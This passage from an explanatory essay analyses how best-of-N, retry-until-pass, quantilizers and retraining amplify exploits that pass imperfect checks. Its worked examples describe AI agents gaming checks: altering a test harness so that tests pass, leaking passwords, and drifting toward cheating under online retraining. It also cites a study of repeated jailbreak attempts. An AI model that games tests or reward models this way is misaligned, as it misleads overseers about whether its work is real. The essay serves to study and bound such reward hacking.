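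The same mistake can hide exploits. Suppose exploits have a base probability of 0.001 on every task and the hard tasks have no honest solutions. If the engineer draws one output per task and inspects those that pass, 0.4% of them are exploits. If the system samples every task until an output passes, 50.1% of the accepted outputs are exploits, including all the accepted outputs for the hard tasks.

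Real sets of tasks often have the same problem. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts by Pythia language models to solve 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to get past the safeguards of leading AI models with 159 harmful prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as it should if attempts are independent. The average of this chance over the whole set usually fell much more slowly, because a small fraction of tasks had extremely low success rates.

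Those low rates are hard to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a nonzero rate below 1/n is too small to resolve with n samples. If 100 draws on a task all fail, an engineer can be about 95% confident that the multiplier is at least 34, but the draws set no upper limit on it.

Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the pass rates of all the tasks, using the number of tasks with no successes to estimate how many have very low rates. In tests on synthetic data, their predictions of the effect of further attempts had about a tenth of the standard method's relative error. But the curve describes the whole set of tasks, so it can't identify the multiplier for a particular task with no successes.

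The average of the multiplier 1/p can even be infinite. This happens when pass rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because 1/p grows so quickly as p approaches zero. The pooled pass rate in that case is 0.5, which would give a multiplier of only 2.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show in *More Bang for the Buck* that the average number of attempts needed to solve a task is infinite when low pass rates are common enough. If the density of tasks with pass rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) for small p, this happens when α is 1 or less. They report that α below 1 is the more common case for language models.

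Their remedy is to move on to another task after each failure and return to the unsolved ones later. With a very large supply of tasks, the average number of attempts per solved task is then 1 divided by the pooled pass rate, or about 4 in the example with two groups. The pooled rate therefore gives the right multiplier for a system that can abandon a task after one failure, which is an extreme cap on attempts, but not for a system that must keep sampling until every task has a passing output.

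## Capped attempts, best-of-N and other ways to keep the bound

The 1/p bound is awkward to rely on because nobody chooses the pass rate p, and p is difficult to measure on hard tasks. An engineer can set a bound directly by capping the number of attempts. If the system makes at most N attempts at a task, no output becomes more than N times as likely as it is under the base distribution, however low p is.

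### Stopping after N attempts

The system can return a passing output a on any of its N attempts. As before, it does so on attempt n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹B(a), so the total is

B(a) × [1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹] = B(a) × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p.

The brackets hold N terms, none larger than 1, so their sum is at most N. They are also the first N terms of the infinite series that adds up to 1/p. The density ratio of a passing output is therefore at most the smaller of N and 1/p.

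If all N attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, the system can return either nothing or its last draw. Returning nothing adds no hidden cost as long as having no answer is harmless. If the system returns its last draw, it returns a given failing output a with probability (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹B(a), because the first N − 1 draws must fail and the last must be a. This probability is at most B(a), so the bound holds either way.

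With a cap, the system may end without a pass. If one draw in 100 passes, this happens 90% of the time with a cap of 10 and 37% of the time with a cap of 100. To get a pass 95% of the time, the cap must be at least 299, and at 299 the multiplier is 95, almost as high as with no cap.

This is unavoidable on a single task, because the capped multiplier equals the chance of getting a pass divided by p. A cap that halves the multiplier also halves the chance of getting a pass. The cap doesn't make the outputs that pass safer either, since exploits still make up the same share of them.

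The cap is more useful when tasks vary in difficulty. The next table applies a cap of 10 to the three tasks from the earlier comparison, where the exploit has a base probability of 0.001 and a hidden cost of 100.

| Chance of honest success per draw | Hidden cost, no cap | Hidden cost, cap of 10 | Chance of a pass within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 10.5% |
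| 0.0001 | 91 | 1.0 | 1.1% |

The easy task is almost unaffected. On the hard tasks, the system usually stops before it finds an exploit, and the engineer doesn't need to know in advance which tasks are hard.

But the cap only holds if the task ends when every allowed attempt fails. An engineer who runs ten more attempts after ten failures has a cap of 20, and one who always tries again has no cap. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about best-of-N. A fixed maximum number of draws limits how far the result can move from the base distribution, but there is no fixed limit if the maximum can keep growing, because the bound increases with the logarithm of the number of draws.

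### Why best-of-N has the same limit

Best-of-N can return an output *a* only if *a* is among its N draws. Each draw produces *a* with probability B(*a*), so the chance that *a* appears is at most N × B(*a*), and the multiplier is at most N. This argument doesn't use the score, so it also applies to a person who reads N drafts and picks a favorite. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove the same limit for best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

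A slightly more general version covers systems that decide after each draw whether to continue. The expected number of times that output a turns up is B(a) times the average number of draws, and the system can't return that output more often than it turns up. The multiplier is therefore at most the average number of draws. For first-accepted sampling, capped or not, the multiplier equals that average.

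This also limits harm during checking. If running a program can cause damage, the rejected programs matter too. The expected hidden cost of all the programs the system draws is the base cost times the average number of draws.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) develops stopping rules of this kind, which balance computation against the risk of missing a better response. It sets its quality benchmark at a percentile of the reward distribution because reward scales vary too much between prompts for a fixed threshold to work. It also treats all responses above the benchmark as equally good, so there is no incentive to keep searching for an extreme score.

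If the score is only pass or fail, best-of-N with random tie-breaking gives the same distribution as capped first-accepted sampling that falls back on its last draw. Both return a pass with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that a single draw passes, and both choose among passing outputs in proportion to their base probabilities. When every draw fails, both return a random failure. The only difference is that best-of-N always makes N draws, while the capped system stops at the first pass. The match depends on random tie-breaking. If best-of-N chose the shortest passing program instead, it would favor short programs, though it would still multiply any program's base probability by at most N.

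Accepting the first output that passes a check can distort the base distribution far more than choosing the best of a batch. Suppose a check passes one draw in 1,000, and it accepts a harmful program with a base probability of one in a million. Uncapped retries return that program once in 1,000 tasks. Best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, even if it has the highest score. Uncapped retries have a smaller maximum effect on a program's probability only when more than about one draw in 16 passes.

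In practice, N is often in this range. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that successful versions of a related training method draw 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, and that the "Pro" tiers of chat models often use techniques related to best-of-N.

### The rules compared on the five outputs

The next table applies these rules to the coding example. The capped systems return their last draw if nothing passes, and the quantilizer draws until an output scores at least 95. The last column gives the exact KL divergence from the base distribution.

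| Rule | Average draws | Honest, working program | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 99, no cap | 100 | 0% | 99.1 | 19 | 4.61 |
| Threshold 99, cap of 10 | 9.6 | 36% | 63.9 | 1.82 | 0.13 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 90% | 93.3 | 1.85 | 1.25 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 90% | 95.4 | 1.90 | 2.30 |
| Threshold 90, cap of 10 | 2.5 | 97% | 91.0 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

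The cap reduces the hidden cost of the strict check from 19 to 1.82, but the system then finds a passing output only 9.6% of the time. Most of its answers are failed outputs, including broken drafts, as with the pass/fail quantilizer. Best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer have nearly the same hidden cost and are much more useful because they use the full score.

The quantilizer has a higher expected score than best-of-10 because it is optimal among rules with a multiplier of at most 10. The last row has the lowest hidden cost because, with a threshold of 90, the system stops after two or three draws and almost never reaches the cap of 10.

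### What KL divergence leaves out

Research on best-of-N usually measures selection by KL divergence instead of by the multiplier. For uncapped first-accepted sampling the two agree, since the divergence, ln(1/p), is the logarithm of the multiplier. For best-of-N with a continuous score, the divergence is

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

With N = 10, the divergence is 1.40 nats, well below the 0.1-quantilizer's 2.30 and about the same as that of a quantilizer with q = 0.25, whose multiplier is only 4. But best-of-10 makes the highest-scoring outputs almost ten times as likely, as the 0.1-quantilizer does. Its divergence is lower than the 0.1-quantilizer's because 35% of its answers come from outside the top tenth, where the ratios are small.

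*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model that produces a good or a bad output with equal probability. Best-of-N then returns the good output with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ. As N grows, the formula increases without limit, but the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This is the ln(1/p) ceiling for a pass/fail check with pass rate p = 1/2.

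The formula is close to exact when no two outputs tie and each output is rare. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. The five-output table is far from this case, so its exact figure for best-of-10 is 1.25, not the formula's 1.40.

Three rules in the table have hidden costs between 1.82 and 1.90, but their KL divergences range from 0.13 to 2.30 nats. KL divergence is an average, so it is a poor guide to harm concentrated in a few rare outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a wider family, the Rényi divergences, which give more weight to high ratios as a parameter α increases. For best-of-10, the bound is 1.40 at α = 1, where it equals the bound on KL divergence, and 1.66 at α = 2. It approaches ln 10, the logarithm of the largest possible multiplier, as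 α goes to infinity.

### Sampling from the top of a batch

With best-of-N, the number N controls both how much computation the system uses and how hard it selects. Sriraman and Block separate the two. They look for the distribution that maximizes

expected score − R × (excess over M),

where R is the highest possible score and M is a limit on the density ratio. The excess is the total probability that a distribution gives to outputs beyond M times their base probabilities. In the coding example with M = 10, the limit allows the harness code a probability of 0.01. A maximizer gives it a probability of 1, so the excess is 0.99 and the objective is 100 − 100 × 0.99 = 1. The 0.1-quantilizer has no excess, and its objective is its expected score of 95.4.

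Moving a small amount of probability from an output above the limit to one below it lowers the expected score by at most R per unit and reduces the penalty by exactly R per unit. Some optimal distribution therefore stays within the limit everywhere. Sriraman and Block prove that the solution is the base distribution conditioned on a score in the top 1/M, with tied outputs at the boundary included at random if necessary.

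That is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which scores highest among rules with a multiplier of at most M. Sriraman and Block do not cite Taylor. They reached the rule while studying a different question, how to choose among a language model's outputs when the reward model is flawed.

Their procedure doesn't require knowing the threshold. The system draws N outputs, ranks them by score, keeps the top N/M (rounded up) and returns one of those at random. With N = 100 and M = 10, it picks at random from the ten best. If N is no larger than M, it keeps only one output, which makes the procedure best-of-N. The multiplier never exceeds M, because an output a is expected to appear N × B(a) times in the batch, and each appearance has at most an M/N chance of being selected.

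They measure performance by win rate, the probability that an output is truly better than a random draw from the base distribution, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the reward model's quality by its pairwise error, ε, which is roughly how often it ranks two random draws in the wrong order. The question is how far each rule falls short of some better model that the engineer would like to match. Up to constant factors, the shortfall is at most

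- N × ε × ln(1/ε), plus the better model's excess over N/ln(1/ε), for best-of-N
- M × ε, plus the better model's excess over M, plus 1/N, for the new rule.

In best-of-N, more draws make it easier to match a model that often produces outputs the base distribution rarely does, but they also increase the first term, which represents exploitation of the reward model's mistakes. In the new rule, that term depends on M, so extra draws only reduce the 1/N.

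In the coding example, if an output's true value is its score minus its hidden cost, the test score misranks only 0.9% of random pairs. The new rule in this table uses M = 10.

| Draws (N) | Best-of-N: win rate | Best-of-N: hidden cost | Top tenth of the batch: win rate | Top tenth of the batch: hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 1.85 | 84% | 1.85 |
| 100 | 68% | 14.9 | 89% | 1.90 |
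| 1,000 | 22% | 66.9 | 91% | 1.90 |

At 1,000 draws, best-of-N has a win rate far below the 50% of a single random draw. The new rule's win rate keeps rising toward the 0.1-quantilizer's 91.4%.

As N grows, the method approaches an exact quantilizer more slowly than the paper's main text suggests. The main text gives an upper bound of 1/N on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The appendix proves a bound of about 1/N only for the difference in win rate as judged by the reward model. With a continuous score and M = 10, the total variation distance is 0.35 at N = 10 and about 0.12 at N = 100, because a batch of 100 often contains fewer than ten outputs from the true top tenth. This doesn't affect the bound on hidden cost, because the multiplier is at most M for every N.

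A win-rate guarantee gives little protection against severe harm. The harness code loses nearly every comparison whether its hidden cost is 100 or 100,000, so increasing that cost barely changes the win rate. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a good expected reward. Protection against rare, severe harm comes instead from the limit on the density ratio.

They prove that, by their own measure of worst-case win rate, no method of sampling and scoring can do much better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method unless users want to be able to draw extra outputs safely. Their new rule still requires someone to choose M. They also prove that the rule of Huang and colleagues, which raises an output's density ratio in proportion to its score above a cutoff, can fall short of their rule on win rate by an arbitrarily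 large factor.

### Finding the point where more draws start to hurt

An engineer choosing N for best-of-N would want to know how true value varies with score. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) plot the average true value of outputs at each percentile u of the score. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of percentile u by N × uᴺ⁻¹, so when N is large, the average true value of the selected outputs depends almost entirely on the highest percentiles. With N = 64, nearly half of the selected outputs come from the top 1%.

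If the curve never falls, more draws never lower the average true value. If the curve rises to one peak and then falls, the average also rises and then falls as N grows. In the coding example, average true value rises to 91.8 at N = 14, then drops to 82.7 at N = 100 and 32.7 at N = 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an equation for the turning point, but solving it requires knowing the true reward at each percentile.

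Gui and colleagues estimate the curve from outputs whose correctness is known. On one half of the data, they test whether the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt are worse on average than a random answer. If so, they choose a cap on N and use the other half to test whether it helps. They applied this to 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. The highest-scoring answers were rarely worse than a random answer, and only in code generation.

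Such data can't rule out problems at larger N. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of outputs rarely appears in a pool of 32, but it can affect most selections once N reaches the thousands. A small N protects against faults nobody has seen, because best-of-16 selects from the top 0.1% at most 1.6% of the time.

A small N may also give up little. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calculates that when true reward follows a bell curve, choosing among N draws raises expected reward by at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, even if the score tracks true reward perfectly. With such a score, the expected gain is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 draws and 3.2 for 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in the possible multiplier roughly doubles the benefit. But if only one draw in 1,000 is useful, a cap of 10 would give up almost all the benefit.

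### Rejecting the highest scores as well

If the highest scores tend to come from exploits, a system could reject the highest-scoring outputs too. It might accept only outputs between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or programs that score from 90 to 95. In the coding example, the second rule would eliminate the hidden cost and give an expected score of about 91.

An upper cutoff slightly weakens the worst-case bound. A quantilizer that uses the whole top tenth has a multiplier of 10, while accepting only the 90th to 99th percentiles gives 1/0.09 = 11.1. If all the hidden cost were in the polished solution, rejecting the two exploits would raise the expected hidden cost from 1.9 to 2.1. Someone who doesn't know where the harm is therefore gains nothing from the cutoff and loses the best honest outputs. But the bound rises by only 11%, so even moderate evidence that the top 1% is unusually harmful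 could justify the cutoff.

The evidence has to be about that particular score. In the earlier example, one program in ten has a value of 10, the rest have a value of 0, and the score adds an error. With the heavy-tailed error, accepting every score of at least 11 gives an average value of 9.3, and accepting only scores from 11 to 15 raises it to 9.7. With the bell-curve error, the same upper cutoff lowers the average from 7.7 to 7.0, because the programs with the highest scores are the most likely to be good.

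A designer who knew the exact distributions of value and error could calculate the single best percentile and would not need to randomize. But small mistakes about those distributions can change that percentile a great deal, and a rule that always returns one particular output has no useful limit on its multiplier.

One proposal for "soft optimization" (selection that stops short of maximizing) sets the cutoff according to how uncertain the value estimates are. The system has a probability distribution over each action's true value instead of a single score. Tests on typical actions show how well these distributions predict true value on average. As with hidden cost, selection can multiply the average prediction error by at most 1/q, once a constant has been added to keep the error from being negative. The system then considers every set of true values consistent with that limit and chooses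 the distribution over actions with the best worst case.

Taylor showed that if the designer knows only a limit on the average absolute error, the answer is always a quantilizer. With the richer estimates, the answer sometimes leaves out the top of the ranking because the system's estimates there are too uncertain. In the proposal's toy examples, these estimates were made by hand. A real system would have to learn them, and they would need to show high uncertainty for exploits unlike anything in the training data. If the system were confidently wrong about an exploit, the estimates would give no reason to leave that exploit out, and only the limit on the density ratio would still protect against it.

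## Many steps, retraining and attempts that depend on each other

The bounds so far cover a single choice from a fixed distribution. A coding agent makes many choices in one task, its rejected attempts may already have changed files or sent messages, and its developers may train the next version on the outputs that passed. In each case, the total effect of selection can be much larger than one would expect from the pass rate of a single check.

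### Checking every step of a long run

Suppose an agent completes a task in 20 steps, each an edit to a program. A check at each step passes half of the edits the agent might make, whatever the earlier edits were. If the system redraws each edit until it passes, every accepted edit becomes twice as likely as under the base distribution. The density ratio of a whole run is the product of the ratios of its steps, which is

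2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

If the system instead checks only once, after the agent has made all 20 edits, and half of all runs pass, the ratio is only 2.

The gap is so large because an unselected run would pass all 20 step checks only about once in a million tries. Redrawing one edit at a time gives the same distribution as redrawing whole runs until one passes every check, but it takes 40 edits on average instead of about 21 million. An engineer who counts attempts would therefore notice a high multiplier when a system redraws whole outputs, but not when it redraws one edit at a time.

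Each check would have to pass 96.6% of edits to keep the whole run's multiplier at 2. Allowing at most two attempts per edit lowers each step's ratio from 2 to 1.5, but the whole run's multiplier is still 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

Quantilizers have the same problem. Carey notes that a task with many steps fits the theory only if an "action" means a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. A 0.01-quantilizer that picks a policy has a multiplier of 100. An agent that takes 100 actions, each from the top 1% of what a person might do at that point, can have a multiplier of 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰.

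A two-step game shows how quantilizing each step separately raises both the score and the multiplier. A player names two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random. With q = 1/8, a quantilizer that chooses both numbers together picks from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Its average score is 1.67 and its multiplier is 8. A quantilizer that chooses each number separately always names numbers of at least 0.875, which raises the average score to 1.875 and the multiplier to 64. An agent that quantilizes each round separately therefore selects much more strongly over the whole series than q suggests. This is a likely reason for Taylor's finding, reported by MIRI, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

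### Harm from single steps and harm from sequences

The million-fold increase matters only if the harm depends on the whole sequence of steps. In one thought experiment, a program decides every minute whether to buy or sell a single share, with a coin toss as the base distribution. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the file as software. One possible sequence of trades encodes a dangerous AI. No trade is harmful by itself, and none has a density ratio above 2, but a selection rule that always picks the next trade in that sequence raises the sequence's probability from 2^(−1,000,000) to 1.

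Most harms are less contrived. Suppose each of the 20 edits has a 0.1% chance of being an exploit, and each exploit does 100 units of damage regardless of the other edits. Without checks, the expected damage is 0.1 units per edit and 2 per run. Checking each edit at a pass rate of 0.5 can at most double the expected damage per edit, so the expected damage per run is at most 4 units. Even if the run had a million steps, checking would at most double its expected damage.

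Some harms require a few edits together. One edit might save passwords to a file, another might make the folder public, and a third might post its address. Selection makes any given combination of three edits at most 2³ = 8 times as likely, however long the run is, because the ratios of the remaining edits average out to 1. If every harm in a task comes from some combination of at most k edits, and the total hidden cost is the sum of the costs of these combinations, the multiplier on expected hidden cost is at most 2ᵏ. This bound is useful to an engineer who can rule out harms that need more than a few steps.

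These calculations assume that earlier edits don't affect the base probabilities of later ones. If the accepted edits lead the agent into a part of the program where exploits are common, the doubling applies to the higher rate found there. An extension of quantilization handles this by assigning the hidden cost to the situations the agent passes through and limiting how much more often the agent is in any situation than a reference policy would be. For a fully described environment with finitely many situations, a computer can find the best such policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the description. In the trading example, though, each situation would have to include the record of past trades, and there are up to 2^1,000,000 possible records.

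Checking only whole runs is safer but achieves less. Picking from the top half of all runs is only one bit of selection, and an ambitious task such as curing cancer needs a run that people would almost never produce. Selecting at every step can reach such a run because the selection compounds, which is also why the bound is lost. Moderation at each step may have some other benefit, but the quantilizer theorem doesn't establish one.

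### When chance decides part of the run

*Scalable Soft Optimization* describes a method that samples whole runs whose total reward reaches a threshold. This is quantilization only if the agent's choices alone determine what happens. To avoid redrawing whole runs, an engineer would train a policy that takes each step as often as passing runs take it from the same point. Kolb warns that this goes wrong in a random environment, because the agent can copy the choices in the passing runs but not the luck that helped them pass. The policy may seek risk or avoid it, depending on the situation.

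The resulting harm can be severe. Suppose the tests need a server that is down half the time. The agent looks at the server's status, then writes an honest program 99.9% of the time and alters the test harness 0.1% of the time. Either passes when the server is up, but only the altered harness passes when it is down. The pass rate is 0.5005, so restarting the whole task until a run passes roughly doubles the frequency of harness alterations, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

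In every passing run where the server was down, the agent had altered the harness. The trained policy, which copies those runs, therefore alters the harness whenever the server is down, which is half the time. If each alteration has a hidden cost of 100, the expected cost is 0.1 for the base distribution, 0.2 with restarts and about 50 for the trained policy. Restarting keeps the expected cost low because it gives the server another chance to be up. A system that kept the same server status and redrew only the program would do as badly as the trained policy.

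### Attempts that do harm before the check

An agent that sends emails or edits a live database can do harm even in attempts that the check later rejects. The expected total harm is the expected harm of one draw from the base distribution times the average number of draws, which for first-accepted sampling is 1/p, where p is the chance that a draw passes. This follows from Wald's identity, which requires that the draws are independent and that the decision to stop never depends on future draws. Earlier failures then don't affect what the next attempt will produce, so every attempt made has the same expected harm.

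The expected cost of all the attempts together is exactly 1/p times the base cost, however good the check is, whereas for the accepted output alone that figure was only an upper limit. The same identity applies to a gambler who bets a dollar at a time on fair coin tosses and stops at the first win. The last bet always wins a dollar, but the gambler only breaks even on average, because the earlier bets lose an average of one dollar.

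In the earlier version of the coding example where every broken draft writes passwords to a log file, the base cost is 0.79 and 40% of programs pass. The accepted program has an expected hidden cost of 0.475, which is lower than the base cost. But the system runs an average of 1.5 broken drafts before it finds a program that passes, and each broken draft leaks passwords at a cost of 1. The expected total is 1.975, which is the base cost divided by the pass rate (0.79/0.4).

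A better check can even slightly increase the total harm. In the original example, where the drafts are harmless, adding the second check, which compares the test files with a clean copy, lowers the accepted program's expected hidden cost from 0.475 to 0.226. But if the harness code does its damage as soon as it runs, the comparison happens too late to prevent it. The expected harm of all the programs together then rises from 0.475 to 0.476, because the stricter check requires slightly more draws. To benefit from the rejection, the engineer has to inspect programs before running them or run them in an isolated copy of the system, where rejecting a program discards its effects.

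Attempts may also depend on each other, as when a model reads the error message from one failure before trying again. Because the accepted output is one of the attempts and hidden cost is never negative, its expected cost is still at most the sum of the expected costs of all the attempts. But the original base distribution no longer determines that sum. Suppose the chance of an exploit with a cost of 100 starts at 0.1% and doubles after every failure. The first attempt has an expected cost of 0.1, and the tenth, if the system gets that far, has an expected cost of about 51. Measuring only first attempts would not reveal this increase, so an engineer would also have to measure later attempts that follow real failures.

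### Retraining on the outputs that passed

Retraining changes the base distribution. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks considers agents that begin by imitating human demonstrations, as a Decision Transformer does. Such an agent can't do much better than the best humans it imitates. To improve further, it acts in its environment, adds its own runs to the training data and learns from the mixture. At each stage, its designer asks for high-reward runs in one of the three ways described earlier: a fixed reward (a satisficer), a percentile of past rewards (a quantilizer) or a weighting by e^reward. As the agent improves during online training, the designer raises the percentile target but leaves the fixed target unchanged.

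Fixed and percentile targets lead to very different results over several rounds. Under ideal retraining, each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of the outputs selected in the round before. If the target is a fixed minimum score, every output meets it after one round, and further rounds change nothing. A percentile target keeps moving. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, so a target of 0.1 reaches a multiplier of 10 after one round, 100 after two and 1,000 after three.

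The table shows the expected hidden cost in the coding example. The weighted column uses the weight e^(score/5), and the last column shows the cost when original human data is mixed into each round.

| Round | Fixed threshold of 90 | Weighted by e^(score/5) | Top tenth | Top tenth, half human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 6.5 | 19 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 13.4 | 100 | 35.2 |
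| 4 | 0.475 | 20.7 | 100 | 100 |

After three rounds, the percentile target returns the harness code every time, as a maximizer would. *When to use quantilization* warns that schemes like this, which alternate between imitating and optimizing, can end up on one fixed action and have unlimited losses.

The fixed threshold stops tightening only if the check is reliable. In the earlier example with flaky tests, programs that depend on the real tests pass 80% of the time and the harness code always passes, so each round of retraining has the same effect as requiring one more pass in a row. The harness code makes up 2.3% of outputs after ten rounds and 67% after thirty. Errors in learning also cause drift. Carey points out that a learned quantilizer sees only a sample of the base distribution and approximates the ideal result, so the theoretical guarantee may not hold for it.

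### The case for a percentile target

Marks was most excited about the percentile version, even though it reaches the maximizer first in the table. The main safety argument for it is that bad behavior should spread slowly enough for people to notice. Suppose the agent remembers 10,000 runs, aims for the top 5%, and stumbles on a way to cheat in one run. That run is one of the 500 best. A model that cheated every time would be a very poor match for the other 499, so retraining should make cheating only a little more common.

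This argument is right about a single round, but cheating compounds over several. Under ideal retraining, with all 10,000 runs replaced each time, each round multiplies the share of runs that cheat by 20, from 0.01% to 0.2%, then 4%, then 80%. Marks acknowledges the drift and warns that an agent left online long enough could come to treat cheating and deception as normal and highly rewarded.

One commenter expected the change to be sudden. If rewards are usually around 100 and a single run earns 10,000, the model might revise its estimate of the range of possible rewards and immediately aim for the new one. Marks replied that the designer calculates the target from the stored runs, so one outlier among 10,000 runs hardly moves it. He added that the model learns to imitate past runs that earned the target reward, rather than to find the surest way of earning it. This answers the objection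 for the design as described, but experiments are needed to show how a real network generalizes from a few striking examples.

Marks distrusts exponential weighting because weighting by e^reward can make a rare action common in a single round. A percentile target of 0.1, by contrast, can raise an output's probability at most tenfold per round. In the table, exponential weighting does less harm from the second round on, but only because dividing the score by 5 makes the weighting gentle. Without the division, the harm is 27 after one round and 72 after three.

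The rate limit is valuable if someone inspects the outputs between rounds and can recognize the exploit. With a target of 0.1, an exploit that starts at one in a million makes up 1% of outputs after four rounds. A review of 300 outputs would then find it about 95% of the time, with two rounds left before it made up all outputs. This is not a reason to prefer a percentile to a fixed target, because with a fixed target the outputs also change slowly, and then stop changing. The percentile's advantage is that it keeps selecting, so outputs continue to improve past the level of the demonstrations, which is the purpose of training online.

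A middle option is to let the target adapt under some constraint. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a quantilizing agent whose threshold is set in advance, and leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust that threshold itself as it interacts with its environment. Marks suggests constraining the data instead, for example by always drawing half of it from the original human runs.

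Half is too little for a demanding target. Let h be the share of human data and q the fraction selected. Each round multiplies the agent's contribution by up to (1 − h)/q, which is 5 when h is 0.5 and q is 0.1. This slows the growth, as the last column of the table shows, but doesn't stop it. The growth levels off only if the agent's own share of the data is smaller than q, and the multiplier then never exceeds

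h/(q − (1 − h)).

With 95% human data and a target of the top tenth, this limit is 19. A simpler way to stop the compounding is to calculate the percentile once, from the human runs alone. This fixes the threshold, so the multiplier stays at 10 if retraining is ideal and the check is reliable.

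## What experiments with imperfect checks have found

The exploit probabilities in the coding example are invented, but experiments can show how often real outputs pass a check while being wrong, whether repeated attempts are independent, and how the share of wrong outputs changes as passes become rarer. The studies closest to first-accepted sampling use a pass/fail check. Others test best-of-N, which picks the output with the highest graded score, so their results apply only partly to first-accepted sampling.

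### Resampling code until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested a procedure almost identical to first-accepted sampling. Their check was the unit tests that come with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. They judged whether a program that passed was correct by using extended versions of both sets, which contain many more tests. From each model, they used at least 200 programs per exercise for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

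Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. If a model retries without limit, its accuracy can't exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. For many weaker models, this ceiling was below the accuracy of a single draw from GPT-4o.

The researchers read ten of the wrong programs and found ordinary mistakes. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they used only whole numbers. Such a program counts as an exploit even though nothing suggests an attempt to cheat.

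Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best cap on attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, no answer earned 0, and a wrong program lost between 0 and 8 points. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even when the score ignored the computation used. With that penalty, another attempt is worthwhile only while fewer than one in five new passes is wrong, because at one in five the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). By about the fifth attempt, more than one in five new passes were wrong.

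This rise is consistent with the earlier result that the number of attempts doesn't affect which passing output the system returns, because that result applies to a single task. Across many tasks, the easy ones finish early, and the remaining ones are mostly hard tasks where a larger share of passes is wrong. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

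Exercises with poor tests caused most of the problem, so better tests should help. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) measured the effect of adding one unusual input to a check on code that language models had repaired after a software interface changed. The share of wrong repairs that the check accepted fell from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for another model. The extra input rejected no correct repairs, but the samples were small, with 43 wrong repairs from the first model and 23 from the second.

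As in the earlier example, an improved check can reduce harm even though it raises the multiplier. If half of all draws were correct, the improvement for gpt-oss-20b would raise the multiplier from 1.3 to 1.8 but cut the share of accepted repairs that are wrong from 34% to 10%.

### Problems that take more attempts

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how false passes vary with the pass rate. The researchers sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a language model needed before an automatic check accepted a solution. Human experts then reviewed a sample of the accepted solutions and found that some had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

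The pass rates in the table are rough estimates, equal to 1 divided by the midpoint of each range of attempts. Multiplying a pass rate by the share of passes that are false gives the chance that a single draw is a false pass.

| Attempts needed | Rough pass rate | Share of passes that were false | False passes per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 28% | 14% |
| 3–4 | 0.29 | 35% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 0.15 | 49% | 7.5% |

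From the top row to the bottom, the multiplier 1/p rises from 2 to 6.5, but the share of passes that are false rises only 1.75-fold. If false passes had stayed as common per draw as in the top row, they would have made up 91% of passes in the bottom row. By these estimates, the model produced fewer false passes per draw on harder problems, and far fewer honest ones. The earlier example kept the exploit's probability fixed as tasks got harder, so it may exaggerate how quickly exploits' share of passes grows.

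The three groups contain different problems, so the table doesn't show the effect of tightening the check on the same problems. The table also depends on careful review. Two language models that judged the same kinds of solutions found at most about half as many false passes as the human experts did.

Rao and colleagues also trained models on the results. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 16 tripled the training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.7 to 20.7. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses among the solutions that took many attempts to find.

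### Tasks that no honest program can pass

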